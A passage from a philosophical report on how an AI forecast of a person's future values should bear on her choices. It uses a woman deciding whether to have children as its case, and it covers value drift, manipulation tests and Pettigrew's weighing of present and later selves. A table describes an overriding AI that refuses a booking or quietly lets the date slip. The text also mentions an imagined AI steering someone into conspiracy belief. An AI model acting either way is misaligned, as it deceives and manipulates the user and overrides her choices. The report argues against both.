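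The researchers preregistered their plan, and the three chatbots had similar effects, so the evidence for the temporary shift is fairly convincing. Its cause is less clear, because people who talked with a chatbot also had several more minutes to think than the readers did. Participants also considered strangers' dilemmas, and they might respond differently to their own.

If Maya discussed her forecast with a chatbot, the conversation might temporarily push her toward independence, even though she was forecast to put family first later. A brief shift could still matter if she made an irreversible decision during it. Rahman and colleagues cite a longer-lasting effect from an experiment by Teng and colleagues. Five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Neither that experiment nor the two described above gave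 people a forecast of their own values and then checked whether their values came to match it.

### An assistant that holds people to their past

Protecting Maya from influence by serving only the values she has already shown would create a different problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose assistants learn their values from the past and, by acting on those values, pull people back toward them. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, the values change at each step as follows:

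Change in the person's values = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

Change in the assistant's model = λ × (V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that best fit the person's surroundings. The number α is how strongly the assistant influences the person's values, w is how fast the person adapts to their surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its model.

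If the surroundings change at a steady rate, the person ends up following them at a constant distance. The delay in steps is (α + λ) / (λ × w), where α is the assistant's pull on the person, λ is the rate at which the assistant updates, and w is the pull of the surroundings. With the simulation's usual settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a person without any pull from an assistant is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 raises the delay to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. If the assistant with the stronger pull updates five times as fast, the delay falls back to 40.

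The full simulation has 60 dimensions of value and 1,000 people, who have assistants and also influence each other. After a sudden change in the surrounding norms, people whose assistants influenced them strongly took longer to recover, and after an extreme change they did not recover. They also kept using the assistants, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, and person and assistant were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. For example, an assistant that has read ten years of Maya's messages about travel might keep planning for her next posting after her daughter is born. Its suggestions might sound so much like her that she would be slow to notice that she no longer wanted to go.

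The simulation shows how anchoring slows change, but it can't show that slower change is worse, because it measures a person's utility by how closely their values match their surroundings. By that measure, someone who resisted a cruel norm would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes morally necessary, but under their proposed solution the assistant would anchor a person less strongly, and update its model of them faster, when their values are far from the surrounding norms. If Maya didn't want children and everyone around her expected women to have them, such an assistant would support her wish least when it was furthest from the norms around her.

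### Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

An assistant can therefore go wrong by changing Maya or by keeping her the same, and a rule against all influence won't help. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing what the AI does only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(the AI's conduct) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

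Telling Maya that she doesn't carry the inherited illness would probably satisfy both her present and later selves. Urging her to have a child wouldn't satisfy her present self. But "every reachable θ" gives a veto to selves that few people would want to consult. A Maya who had taken heroin every day for a year might object to advice that would have kept her off it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is often too strict, and in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing once Maya has asked for a forecast, since refusing might worry or influence her too.

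Another approach is to add the person's meta-preferences to the model, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues, citing 2022 work by Matija Franklin and colleagues, suggest this so that a person can approve or reject a change itself. This would distinguish Bob from the piano player if she wanted to come to love practising and he didn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. For Maya, it has the same problem as relying on her wishes about growth under CEV, which is that those wishes are uninformed. And an AI that can influence her preferences can presumably influence her meta-preferences too.

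*Constructive Alignment* sets conditions on how a person's values change over time. The changes should be coherent, based on accurate beliefs and endorsed on reflection, and they should leave the person more able to direct their own life. They should also stay within limits on manipulation, though manipulation is the term that needs defining. Since Maya might endorse either life, the requirement of accurate beliefs is more useful to her than endorsement. That requirement would rule out an AI that told her only about happy parents, even if she later thanked it.

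Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, agreed on by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. Many roles already have such standards. A good doctor, for example, tells a patient the odds of good and bad outcomes from an operation and doesn't press for a decision that suits the hospital. This seems the best starting point for forecasts, because such standards apply to what the AI does rather than to whether Maya later approves, and the AI's influence could have produced her approval. No profession yet has much experience of forecasting people's values, though, so someone would have to work out the standards.

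Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest measures such as presenting both options by default, reminding people that a simulated life is only one possibility, and letting them correct a future self that seems wrong. These are sensible, but the balanced condition in their experiment had the highest rate of changed choices, so an AI can avoid favouring one option and still change people's minds.

Another test is whether a forecast would affect Maya in the same way if she knew how the AI had selected and worded it. If she learned that the AI had left out the unhappy parents, for instance, she would probably discount what it told her. This test catches deliberate manipulation, but it could miss the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, which nobody had designed and which people's opinions of the chatbots didn't predict. That shift had gone by the next task, so a simple precaution would be to ask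 Maya again on another day, without an AI, before she did anything irreversible.

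## How to weigh present values against forecast ones

Even if the AI's forecast is correct and nobody has used it to push Maya either way, she still has to decide how much weight to give the values it predicts relative to the ones she has now.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats weighing present values against forecast ones as a kind of group decision, in which the members are the person's past, present and possible future selves. Someone choosing for a group can rely on their own beliefs about the facts, because every member wants accurate beliefs. But the members could fairly complain if the chooser consulted only the chooser's tastes. Pettigrew concludes that a person should use their present probabilities, updated on the evidence, and average the utilities of their different selves.

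### A weighted average

Leaving out past selves, the value of an outcome is:

Value = (1 − w) × present self's utility + w × later self's utility

The weight *w* is a number from 0 to 1, and a higher number gives the later self more say. Only the selves who exist in an outcome help to rate it. The later parent therefore rates parenthood, a later childless Maya rates childlessness, and neither rates the other's life. With made-up utilities, Maya's choice looks like this:

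| Outcome | Present self | Later self in that outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying childless | 6 | 7 | 6 + w |
| Having a child | 4 | 9 | 4 + 5w |

The options tie when 6 + *w* = 4 + 5*w*, so the break-even weight is *w* = 0.5. With a lower weight Maya should stay childless, and with a higher one she should have a child. If she were unsure how either life would go, she would use these averages as the utilities in the expected utility formula.

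A smaller weight is enough in Pettigrew's main example. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work 3 and conservation 5. Police work would teach her to value conformity, which would raise her rating of police work to 10. Becoming a conservation officer would leave her rating of conservation at 5. She should join the police if the weight given to her later self's values is above 2/7.

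A weight close to 1 on forecast values has the strange effect of favoring whichever choice would turn Maya into the person most pleased with her life. A similar goal led Carroll and colleagues' imaginary AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### The same values in different numbers

The calculation assumes that the parent's 9 and the present Maya's 4 are on the same scale, but the parent's preferences don't guarantee this. The standard way to measure utilities, which Pettigrew traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose the parent is indifferent between her current life and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome she can think of and a 0.1 chance of the worst. Her life scores 9 if we score the worst outcome 0 and the best 10, but 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 if we score them 2 and 7.

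The second set of scores is just the first set halved, with 2 added. Both describe the same preferences, and the parent would make the same choices whichever we used. But if we put 6.5 into Maya's table, having a child is worth 4 + 2.5w. Even with *w* at 1 this comes to only 6.5, which is less than the 7 for staying childless, so no weight favours parenthood. The weight Maya needs changes quickly with the parent's number:

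| Parent's rating of parenthood | Weight at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 6.5 | None |

Pettigrew compares the mistake to calculating the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. To convert one scale to another, we need two reference points, because we have to know how big its units are and where its zero is.

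Suppose we somehow knew that the present Maya and the parent value a quiet year at home equally, and that the present Maya gives it 4. We still couldn't choose between the parent's two scales, because the second halves each score on the first and adds 2, which leaves a 4 unchanged. If we also knew that they value a month of flu equally, at 2, we could choose the first scale, since the flu would score 3 on the second. Parenthood would then get 9.

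### Looking for reference points

According to Pettigrew, R. A. Briggs was the first to raise this problem for a person's different selves, in 2015. Economists have long faced the same problem with different people, and Pettigrew tries several of their solutions.

The economist John Harsanyi relied on empathy. Maya would ask herself, for example, whether she would rather be her present self losing her own job or her later self watching her child lose one. With enough comparisons, she could put both selves on one scale. But if Paul is right, Maya can't imagine the parent's position well enough to answer. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* identifies two further flaws. A person couldn't take on some attributes without ceasing to be who they are. People may also prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Maya might prefer the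 parent's life because she thinks she owes her own mother a grandchild.

The zero-one rule assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects with the example of a man who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the outcome scored 0, which raises his utility for a lemon ice cream even though he likes ice cream no more than before. Having a child would probably distort Maya's utilities in the same way. The child's death would become her worst outcome, and her fear of it would by itself raise the score of an ordinary evening at home.

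A third method is to look for things that the change leaves alone. As a police officer, Aneri might say she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as she used to, which seems to provide two reference points. Pettigrew replies that a utility belongs to a whole outcome, including her job. She now gives a higher value to eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer and a lower value to eating it as a conservation officer. Chocolate still makes her day better than vanilla does by the same amount, but that comparison fixes only the size of the units on her utility scale, not its zero.

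In an ordinary group decision, this would be enough, because adding 3 to all of one member's utilities would raise every option's value by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But Maya's options produce different later selves, so adding 3 to the parent's utilities raises the value of having a child by 3w and leaves the value of staying childless unchanged.

Pettigrew himself proposes that the later self compare differences in value. Suppose the present Maya rates an exciting posting 8 and a dull one 3. As a parent, she might judge that her regard for parenthood has risen by as much as the gap between those two ratings, which is 5. Since she used to rate parenthood 4, her new rating would be 4 + 5 = 9 on her old scale. A second such judgment, about another outcome, would fix the rest of the parent's scale.

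This is easier for people than reporting the absolute intensity of a desire, and it is the most promising of these methods. But it depends on the parent accurately remembering how much she used to want things, and Maya needs the answer before she becomes a parent. An AI could forecast the answer if researchers had asked parents to make such comparisons and had also recorded their ratings before they had children. The forecast would have a wide margin of error, and the table above shows how much a difference between 7 and 9 matters.

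Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, doubts that there is a common scale. He describes Simone, who is deciding whether to have children and will later strongly prefer whichever option she chose. How well a life satisfies someone's preferences depends on the range of options they consider, and how happy it makes them depends on their experiences and the standards they have learned to apply. Because Simone's two possible later selves would differ in these ways, Baumann thinks neither option has to be better for her, and that the same is true of many big decisions.

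His argument is persuasive about close cases, but some comparisons across selves are probably possible. If Maya would be desperate to escape her life as a parent but would enjoy a childless one, few people would call the two lives incomparable just because the two selves judge by different standards. A rough scale is enough to rule out parenthood in that case. But Maya expects that she would be glad to have either life, and a rough scale may not show which is better.

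### Present values, later values and approval from within

Maya could avoid the problem of scale by using only her present ratings, which are 6 for childlessness and 4 for parenthood. According to Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, McQueen proposed something like this in 2017. On his account, people should decide by the values and commitments they endorse now, regardless of how they will change, and can then justify the decision to others it affects.

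A rule of this kind can still recommend change. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and dislikes jokes, but wishes he cared slightly more about frivolity, so his present values give him a reason to spend time with a funnier friend. The rule does worse with Erik. His pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, for £50 now. Erik loves fast rides, but he probably won't at ninety, and it would be silly to buy the trip because of his present tastes. A defender could reply that Erik also cares now about whether he will enjoy himself at ninety. That seems true, but then his later values do count, and Maya has to ask how much she cares about the values she would have as a parent instead of how much weight to give them.

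Baumann goes to the other extreme. He thinks that when Simone asks what will be best for her, she is asking on behalf of her future self, so her present preferences are irrelevant. This view works in Erik's case, but it would also justify a year of daily heroin use, because the user would come to prefer it. It can't settle Simone's choice either, because each of her possible later selves would prefer the life that self has.

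A related rule favours lives that the person would approve of while living them. Both of Maya's possible lives pass, so the rule doesn't help her choose. In other cases, neither option passes. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. In a similar example from Pettigrew, writing a book would raise a novelist's literary standards until the book no longer met them, but if she didn't write it, she would keep her old standards and wish she had.

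Such people must choose one option or the other, so the rule has to allow for degrees of approval. Baumann reports that Bykvist and Phillip Bricker recommend the life with the greatest overall satisfaction of the preferences the person would have in it. On this view, the novelist should choose the milder disappointment, which sounds right. For Maya, if we consider only her later selves, we would have to compare 9 with 7, which raises the problem of scale again. Baumann adds that it is unclear how to combine thousands of satisfied and frustrated preferences into one score for a life.

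### Values a person would hate to acquire

Parfit's young Russian socialist expects to lose his ideals after he inherits his land, so he arranges in advance to give it away. Pettigrew's more modern example is Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to donate 10 per cent of his pension payments to charity. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want the money to go to his children. Each man's present values favour the gift, but the values he expects to have later count against it.

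A weighted average is easier to calculate for them than for Maya. If the Russian will lose his ideals whether or not he gives up the land, the same later self rates both outcomes. Adding 3 to all of that self's utilities then raises both averages by the same amount and doesn't change which is higher, so we only need to know how large his units are relative to the present self's.

Many people will sympathize with the young Russian. But a young bigot who expects to grow tolerant might tie up his fortune so that his older self can't give any of it to the people he now despises. He has the same reason to distrust his later self, and few of us would want him to succeed. Our sympathies seem to depend on which values are better, and a rule based only on when someone holds a value ignores this.

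The weight could instead depend on how much the two selves have in common. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares a person's survival to a nation's. A nation's survival consists of continuities, such as those of its people and political system, which an event like the Norman Conquest can weaken. If a person's survival is similar, a later self may be more or less closely connected to the present one. Suppose Maya gives a weight of 0.5 to her later self if she stays childless, but only 0.3 if she becomes a parent, because she would have less in common with that self. Staying childless is still worth 6.5, but having a child is now worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5.

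These weights match how many people feel about becoming someone very different. But they favour staying the same in almost every choice, and they would support the bigot's present values as much as the Russian's.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this reasoning in 2009, and Pettigrew adapts one of her examples. In it, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and prefer having had that child to having had the different, healthy child she would have conceived later.

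If Deborah conceives now, she will be glad she did, but clearly she should still wait. One reason is that she would also be glad if she had waited. Suppose the present Deborah rates conceiving now 2 and waiting 8, and the later Deborah would rate having her child 9 whichever choice she had made. A weighted average of the present and later ratings then favours waiting whenever the later rating has a weight below 1. But if she would be slightly more attached to a sick child, and so would rate having that child 10, the average would favour conceiving now whenever the later rating had a weight above 6/7.

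This looks like the wrong answer, although the illness complicates the case by giving Deborah a moral reason to wait. Sebo and Paul mention a choice without that complication in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*. Someone wants one child, but knows that if she had twins, she would then prefer having twins. Few people would consider this a reason to try for twins. Similarly, Maya's forecast that she would be glad to be a parent answers the worry that she would be miserable, but it isn't a reason to prefer parenthood to another life she would also be glad of.

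The difficulty remains when one later self would be happier than the other. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul (2022) describe someone who could become a dentist and report a happiness of +4, or become a pianist and report +2 but say that a life devoted to music is much more satisfying. An AI that maximized happiness would recommend dentistry. Paul objects that the extra happiness might come from replacing the person's present preferences rather than satisfying them.

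Bloom replies that people want meaning and purpose as well as happiness, and that an AI could forecast these too. For example, there is some evidence that parents have fewer pleasant experiences than other people but find their lives more meaningful. He also points out that nobody can choose between two options without ranking them on a common scale.

Bloom is right that happiness is too narrow a measure. But a longer list of the dentist's ratings would still record only how the dentist sees things, and Paul asks why the dentist's view should count. A weighted average gives a partial answer, because the present self gives higher ratings to the career that extends what the person already cares about. People do manage to rank such options, but they may have invented a common scale rather than found one.

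### When the judge has changed for the worse

A later self might approve of her life because the change has damaged her judgment. Sebo and Paul give the example of an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. She takes a job in finance to give away the salary, but later decides that she needs to spend more of it on herself in order to do the most good. She may have learned something about what the work demands, or she may be rationalizing habits she picked up from her new colleagues, and the two could feel the same to her.

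In *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), Paul presents this as a problem for anyone who tries to keep an open mind. A person who cares about the truth should be willing to consider evidence that might change their view. But if getting the evidence means taking on another outlook, doing so may corrupt their ability to assess it, while refusing may mean missing the truth. Government nudges, which try to steer people toward better choices, raise a similar problem. In a paper on these nudges, Pettigrew credits Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) with the point that a person may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values.

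Maya can test for corruption by asking whether becoming a parent produces approval however the life turns out. Asking the parent wouldn't rule it out, because she would presumably say that her judgment was fine. If parenthood always produced approval, the parent's approval would be no evidence of how her life had gone. But some parents regret having children, so approval from a parent is probably some evidence. A year of heroin would do much worse on this test if nearly every user came to rank the drug first even as the rest of their life fell apart. The test is incomplete, because an experience could corrupt most people and spare a few, but it gives Maya a reason to put more weight on the parent's judgment than on the addict's.

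### How people choose between possible selves

Psychologists ran four small online experiments on how people make such trade-offs. In the first two, participants imagined two doors, one leading to five minutes of mild electric shock and the other to five minutes with a fluffy puppy. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65.

The first group could press a button that would make the puppy 20 points more pleasant, and 71 per cent said they would. A second group could press a button that would make the shock more pleasant than the puppy for five minutes. Only 31 of 64 people (48 per cent) said they would press it, although anyone who did would have enjoyed the shock more than the puppy when they walked through the door.

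The researchers explained this with a weighted average much like Pettigrew's and estimated that people give their present preferences a weight of about 0.1. That would make *w* 0.9. With Maya's original numbers, having a child would then be worth 8.5 and staying childless 6.9.

The experiment can't support such a precise estimate. In the researchers' example, the button made the shock 20 points better than the puppy. Using the average ratings, both the present self and the changed self would rate the puppy 70, but the present self would rate the shock −65 and the changed self would rate it 90. Pressing is the better choice if the present self's weight is below about 0.13. On this model, about half of the participants had a weight below 0.13, and the rest could have had any weight from 0.13 to 1.

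A third group could press a button that would make them certain the puppy was behind the left-hand door, whether or not it was. Of the 64 people in this group, 24 said they would press it. The researchers suggest that people see their preferences as partly arbitrary but think a belief needs a reason. This is plausible, but the difference between 31 and 24 could easily be due to chance.

The fourth experiment offered an imaginary device that could make people happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. Of 107 people, 54 chose no change, 30 chose more happiness and 23 chose more intelligence. The people who chose happiness thought losing intelligence would change them less than the people who chose intelligence thought it would. This fits a term the researchers had added to their model after the earlier experiments. The term represents how much a person likes or dislikes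 becoming different, whatever the new life is like.

Even a modest dislike of becoming such a different person could decide Maya's case. With *w* at 0.9, having a child leads by 1.6 points, so she should stay childless if that dislike counts for more than 1.6 points. But many participants who refused the device said they were content as they were, so they may have seen no need to change. Five minutes with a puppy or a shock is also very different from parenthood, and none of the experiments asked people to give up a value they had built their plans around.

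## What authority a correct forecast would have

Suppose Maya asks the AI, which manages her appointments, to book a sterilization, and the AI correctly predicts that if she had a child, she would come to value family life above her present plans. What the AI should do depends on how much authority a correct forecast has over the person it describes.

| Authority | What it means for Maya | What the AI does about the appointment |
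|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She may use the forecast in making up her mind | Offers her the forecast, then books |
| Advice | She has a reason to do what her later self would favour | Recommends against it, but books if she still wants it |
| Override | Others may act on her later values against her present wishes | Refuses to book, or quietly lets the date slip |

A forecast can be excellent evidence of what Maya would value without giving her a reason to want that life. Even if it does give her a reason, other people may still not have permission to act for her.

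### Deferring to a better judge

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligent AI's opinion whenever we can because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. He applies the principle to choosing the AI's goals. Our present views about what is valuable may be badly wrong, so he thinks it is better to have the AI work out what is valuable than to build our own views into it.

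The argument for treating forecasts as evidence is strong. If the AI has a long record of accurate forecasts and gives a probability of 0.9 that Maya would put family first, while she would have guessed 0.3, she should move most of the way to 0.9 unless she has relevant information that the AI lacked. People already give similar weight to a radiologist's reading of a scan.

Maya can accept everything the AI predicts and still not know how much weight to give her later self's values. Villiger argues that no AI can answer this, because it is a normative question, not a predictive one. Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence would be better than us at normative questions too. If there is a correct weight, that reply has some force, and the AI's recommendation should count as advice. But if Maya's own idealized attitudes determine what is good for her, there may be no correct weight, and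 the AI could only report the conflicting answers that different versions of her would give.

Knowing best what someone should do also doesn't give you the right to make them do it. A dietitian who knows exactly what a client ought to eat still has no right to lock the client's fridge. Bostrom's principle is about what to believe, so using it to justify overriding someone's choice requires a further premise about who is entitled to decide. This premise is easy to overlook with a very powerful AI, because the same system forms the opinion and acts on it.

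### Overruling a patient who can decide

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed the P4 for people who have lost the capacity to choose their own treatment. According to Villiger, Schwan suggested a wider use in 2024, writing that a P4 might "help justify overruling a capacitated patient's decision" when there is good reason to think the decision goes against the patient's more fundamental commitments. Villiger notes that this implies the P4 could identify patients' values better than they can, even if they say they know their own values.

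Imagine a man who has said for years that he would put up with anything to see his grandchildren grow up. He now refuses a routine operation because he is afraid of the anaesthetic. He understands the diagnosis and the risks, so he is capable of deciding. Someone who agrees with Schwan might say that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a refusal expresses less of it when it conflicts with what the person cares about most.

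This would be a good reason for the doctor to remind him of his grandchildren and ask again tomorrow. If he still refuses, the conflict counts against the prediction as well as against his decision. Perhaps he cares less about seeing them grow up than he used to say, or fears the anaesthetic more than anyone realized. His refusal is new information about his values, and the doctor can ask him about it directly.

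Schwan's suggestion doesn't apply to Maya, because it appeals to commitments that the patient already has, and Maya's wish to stay childless fits hers. To override her, someone would have to argue that commitments she might acquire outrank the ones she holds. The girl who refused a heart transplant and was glad at 18 that she had changed her mind is a different case, because she was a child in mortal danger, and adults routinely make decisions for children. Her later gratitude is evidence that the transplant was right for her, but any right to insist on it would have come from her age and the danger she was in.

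Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that accurate prediction isn't enough to respect even an unconscious patient's autonomy. They accept that current practice is poor, since relatives and other surrogates correctly predict what a patient would want in less than 70 per cent of hypothetical cases. But they argue that a prediction could be correct by chance, whereas respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying that person's own reasons, which only another autonomous agent can fully do. They add that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) can't take moral responsibility for a decision about someone's life.

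A doctor who tosses a coin and happens to pick the treatment the patient wanted hasn't respected her wishes. But a doctor who relies on a well-tested predictor does so because it tracks those wishes, which is more like following a written instruction. A written instruction isn't an autonomous agent either, but a doctor can respect the patient's wishes by following it, and perhaps a doctor could do the same with a forecast. The objection to using a forecast is much stronger when the patient is awake, because then a doctor who consults the machine instead of asking her is ignoring reasons she could give.

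Starke and Jox also doubt that relatives will be able, or allowed, to choose differently once a predictor has proved more accurate than they are. The hospital may have introduced the prediction as evidence, but it will in effect settle the decision. They also expect that people in distress will be tempted to defer to the predictor on a decision they would rather not face. Something similar could happen to Maya without any AI overriding her. If her mother, her partner and her doctor all knew that the forecast was reliable, they might treat her wish to stay childless as a mistake she hadn't noticed yet.

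### A right to find out for oneself

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. In one example, Adam is considering becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie is considering trying to stop him. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation.

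To decide whether to interfere, Charlie could ask whether parenthood would change Adam for the worse, whether interfering would be in Adam's best interests, or whether becoming a parent would fail to maximize Adam's expected utility. Akhlaghi thinks all three tests fail, partly because Charlie can't know the answers. Even if Charlie is a father who felt love when he held a baby, Adam might feel fear and resentment. And if Charlie did know the answers, he would still have to decide whether the present Adam's interests matter or the later Adam's. Akhlaghi doesn't conclude that interference is always wrong, since other people may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to discover what it would be like.

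Akhlaghi proposes that people have a moral right to revelatory autonomy, meaning the right to decide for themselves to discover, through a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-making. People can't control who a transformative experience will turn them into, but they can choose whether to find out, and making that choice helps them see the resulting self as their own. Other considerations can outweigh the right, such as the lives of the victims when someone chooses to kill. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so interfering with someone's decision to go to university needs more justification than interfering with their decision to eat a first cheeseburger.

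A correct forecast would remove part of Akhlaghi's case against the three tests, because Charlie could learn from an AI how Adam would come to value fatherhood. It would not settle whether the interests that count are those Adam has now or those he would have as a father. Self-making would also keep its value, since people who marry knowing exactly how marriage will change them have still chosen to be changed. The forecast might leave Adam less to discover, but if Paul is right, Adam would still have to find out what fatherhood is like.

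Akhlaghi claims that even a rational argument can violate this right. Someone can present an argument too early or too forcefully, before the other person has had a chance to think (a point he takes from George Tsai). They can also argue as if they were in a privileged position to know what the choice would be like for that person. An AI with a correct forecast would be in a privileged position to know what Maya would value. It could honestly say so, provided it didn't also claim to know what being a mother would feel like to her.

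According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he finished the paper, Akhlaghi grants that some advice, such as factual information, is permissible when the person has asked for it. So the AI could give Maya its forecast if she asked. Offering it once before she did something irreversible also seems reasonable. Even if the forecast was entirely true, raising it every few days while she was deciding would be much harder to defend.

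Akhlaghi is mainly concerned with people who want to undergo a change, but Maya wants to avoid one. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right to refuse a transformative experience and so affirm the life they have already made for themselves, which covers Maya's case. Silver thinks this right matters even when morality seems to demand the change, because someone who meets the demand gives up the right along with whatever else they lose by changing. Maya's case for refusing is stronger, since no one claims she has a duty to have a child.

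However, we probably don't need a special right. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, argue that ignorance is at least as much a problem for Akhlaghi's right as for the tests he rejects. They also say that the right can't apply to many transformative choices and would apply to many that probably aren't transformative. They agree with him that interference, including attempts at persuasion, is justified much less often than people assume.

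This conclusion seems right. Even if parenthood would leave Maya's values exactly as they are, it would be wrong to make her have a child. Her ordinary right to control her own life and body already rules out overriding her choice, whatever the AI can or can't predict. Akhlaghi mostly adds a warning about how to give advice.

### An AI that picks the better job

Bloom and Paul disagree about whether reliable data and a free choice are enough. They start with a joke in which an expert on decision-making, agonizing over a job offer, shouts "For God's sake, this is serious!" when a friend tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up, as she teaches.

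They then imagine that she could hire a benevolent AI to choose for her. It would find out how much people like her had enjoyed each job, put their answers on a common scale and pick the job with the highest score. She would probably say afterward that the job had made her happier than the alternative would have. But the decision would lack autonomy because she hadn't made it herself. It would also lack authenticity, which requires an imaginative grasp of the life being chosen. In a second version, the AI only supplies the numbers, and she does the arithmetic and picks the job herself. Her choice is then autonomous but still not authentic.

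Bloom and Paul agree that people want to make important decisions themselves, so neither defends the version in which the AI declines the job for someone. They disagree about the second version. Bloom thinks someone who trusts the data and chooses freely has all they need, as long as the data cover more than happiness. Paul thinks people recognize at some level that such a decision will change who they are. On her view, someone deciding whether to have a child would need more than the fact that parenthood made 65 per cent of people happier, because they would also want to understand what life as a parent would be like.

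Bloom's position supports treating a forecast as evidence, and even as fairly weighty advice. It does not support overriding anyone, because he requires the person to keep the final choice. Paul objects mainly to treating the AI's ranking as advice. She does not object to people consulting data, and both she and Bloom expect prospective parents to look at research and talk to people with children.

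Paul's requirement may be impossible to meet on her own view of transformative experience, as the chapter concedes. If so, Maya can't choose authentically with or without the forecast. Ignoring the AI wouldn't give her the understanding she lacks, so her lack of understanding is a poor reason to ignore it. Paul is still right that Maya will probably feel something is missing if a number is all she has.

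Bloom and Paul agree that how much people care about authenticity is an empirical question. They cite Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo's 2022 paper *Deciding to Be Authentic*, which found that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters. In some of its experiments, changing how important authenticity was in a decision also affected how far people endorsed advice from experts or algorithms.

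This is evidence that people want some decisions to come from themselves, and it helps to explain the joke. It is weaker evidence for Paul's view, because an intuitive choice needn't involve imagining anything. Bloom and Paul say that a decision based on a gut feeling can be autonomous without being authentic in their sense. Someone who decides to have a child on a gut feeling may have no better idea of what parenthood will be like than someone who decides with a spreadsheet. And even if nearly everyone disliked choosing by numbers, the numbers might still be a good guide.

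### Alienation from the later self

Paul has another objection to choosing on the basis of other people's data, which Villiger divides into two parts using Paul's terms. Epistemic alienation is being cut off from the values that guide the decision, because they come from the average member of some group rather than the person choosing. Maya would experience this if she chose to have a child because most parents in a survey were glad they had. Metaphysical alienation is being cut off from the person the choice would create. Maya would experience this if she knew exactly what she would value as a mother but couldn't see that mother as herself.

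Villiger's dilemma about the data behind a forecast suggests that an AI can't remove epistemic alienation. This matters less if the forecast is correct about Maya in particular, because it would then describe the values she would later have, although she would still know them only secondhand.

Metaphysical alienation is harder to deal with, because a more accurate forecast wouldn't necessarily make the later self feel less like a stranger. Villiger doubts that Maya could get to know her later self by talking to a "digital twin plus parenthood", because the twin would only imitate that self and someone who had raised a child. He sees no reason why this should work better than talking to an actual parent who used to be much like Maya.

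The twin would have some advantages over that parent. It could reproduce Maya's memories of her twenties, answer in her own turns of phrase and name the old friends she would lose touch with. This might well make her feel closer to it, but she could feel close to a simulation without recognizing herself in the person it represents. The feeling could also make her trust a bad forecast as easily as a good one.

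The forecast is still evidence despite either kind of alienation. Someone may feel no connection with the 80-year-old they will become and still have good reason to believe that this person will need a pension. But alienation does weaken the forecast as advice. Rosati argued, in discussing idealized selves, that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Maya may find no such connection in the mere fact that a later self she can't identify with would be pleased.

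### Values that are partly made

So far, this report has treated Maya's later values as facts about her that an AI might predict correctly. Several philosophers think that people partly create their own values, which would limit what even a perfect forecaster could tell a person.

Some choices may not have a better option for an AI to find. Villiger discusses someone who could become a doctor and help others or become a philosopher and pursue truth. These careers might be what Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, and tossing a coin would be a strange way to choose between them. The person can settle the choice by committing to one career, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. They might, for instance, resolve to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being.

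An AI that learns from people's behaviour could easily mistake a decision for a preference. If tennis and football are on a par for someone who then commits to tennis, they will play tennis next week just as if they had always preferred it, and the AI would report that they do. Villiger thinks an AI can still help by suggesting considerations that the person then examines and adopts. If the person merely did what the AI said, they would have no reason of their own for the choice. If Maya's two possible lives are on a par, the AI could correctly predict her satisfaction in both but wrongly tell her that one is the better choice.

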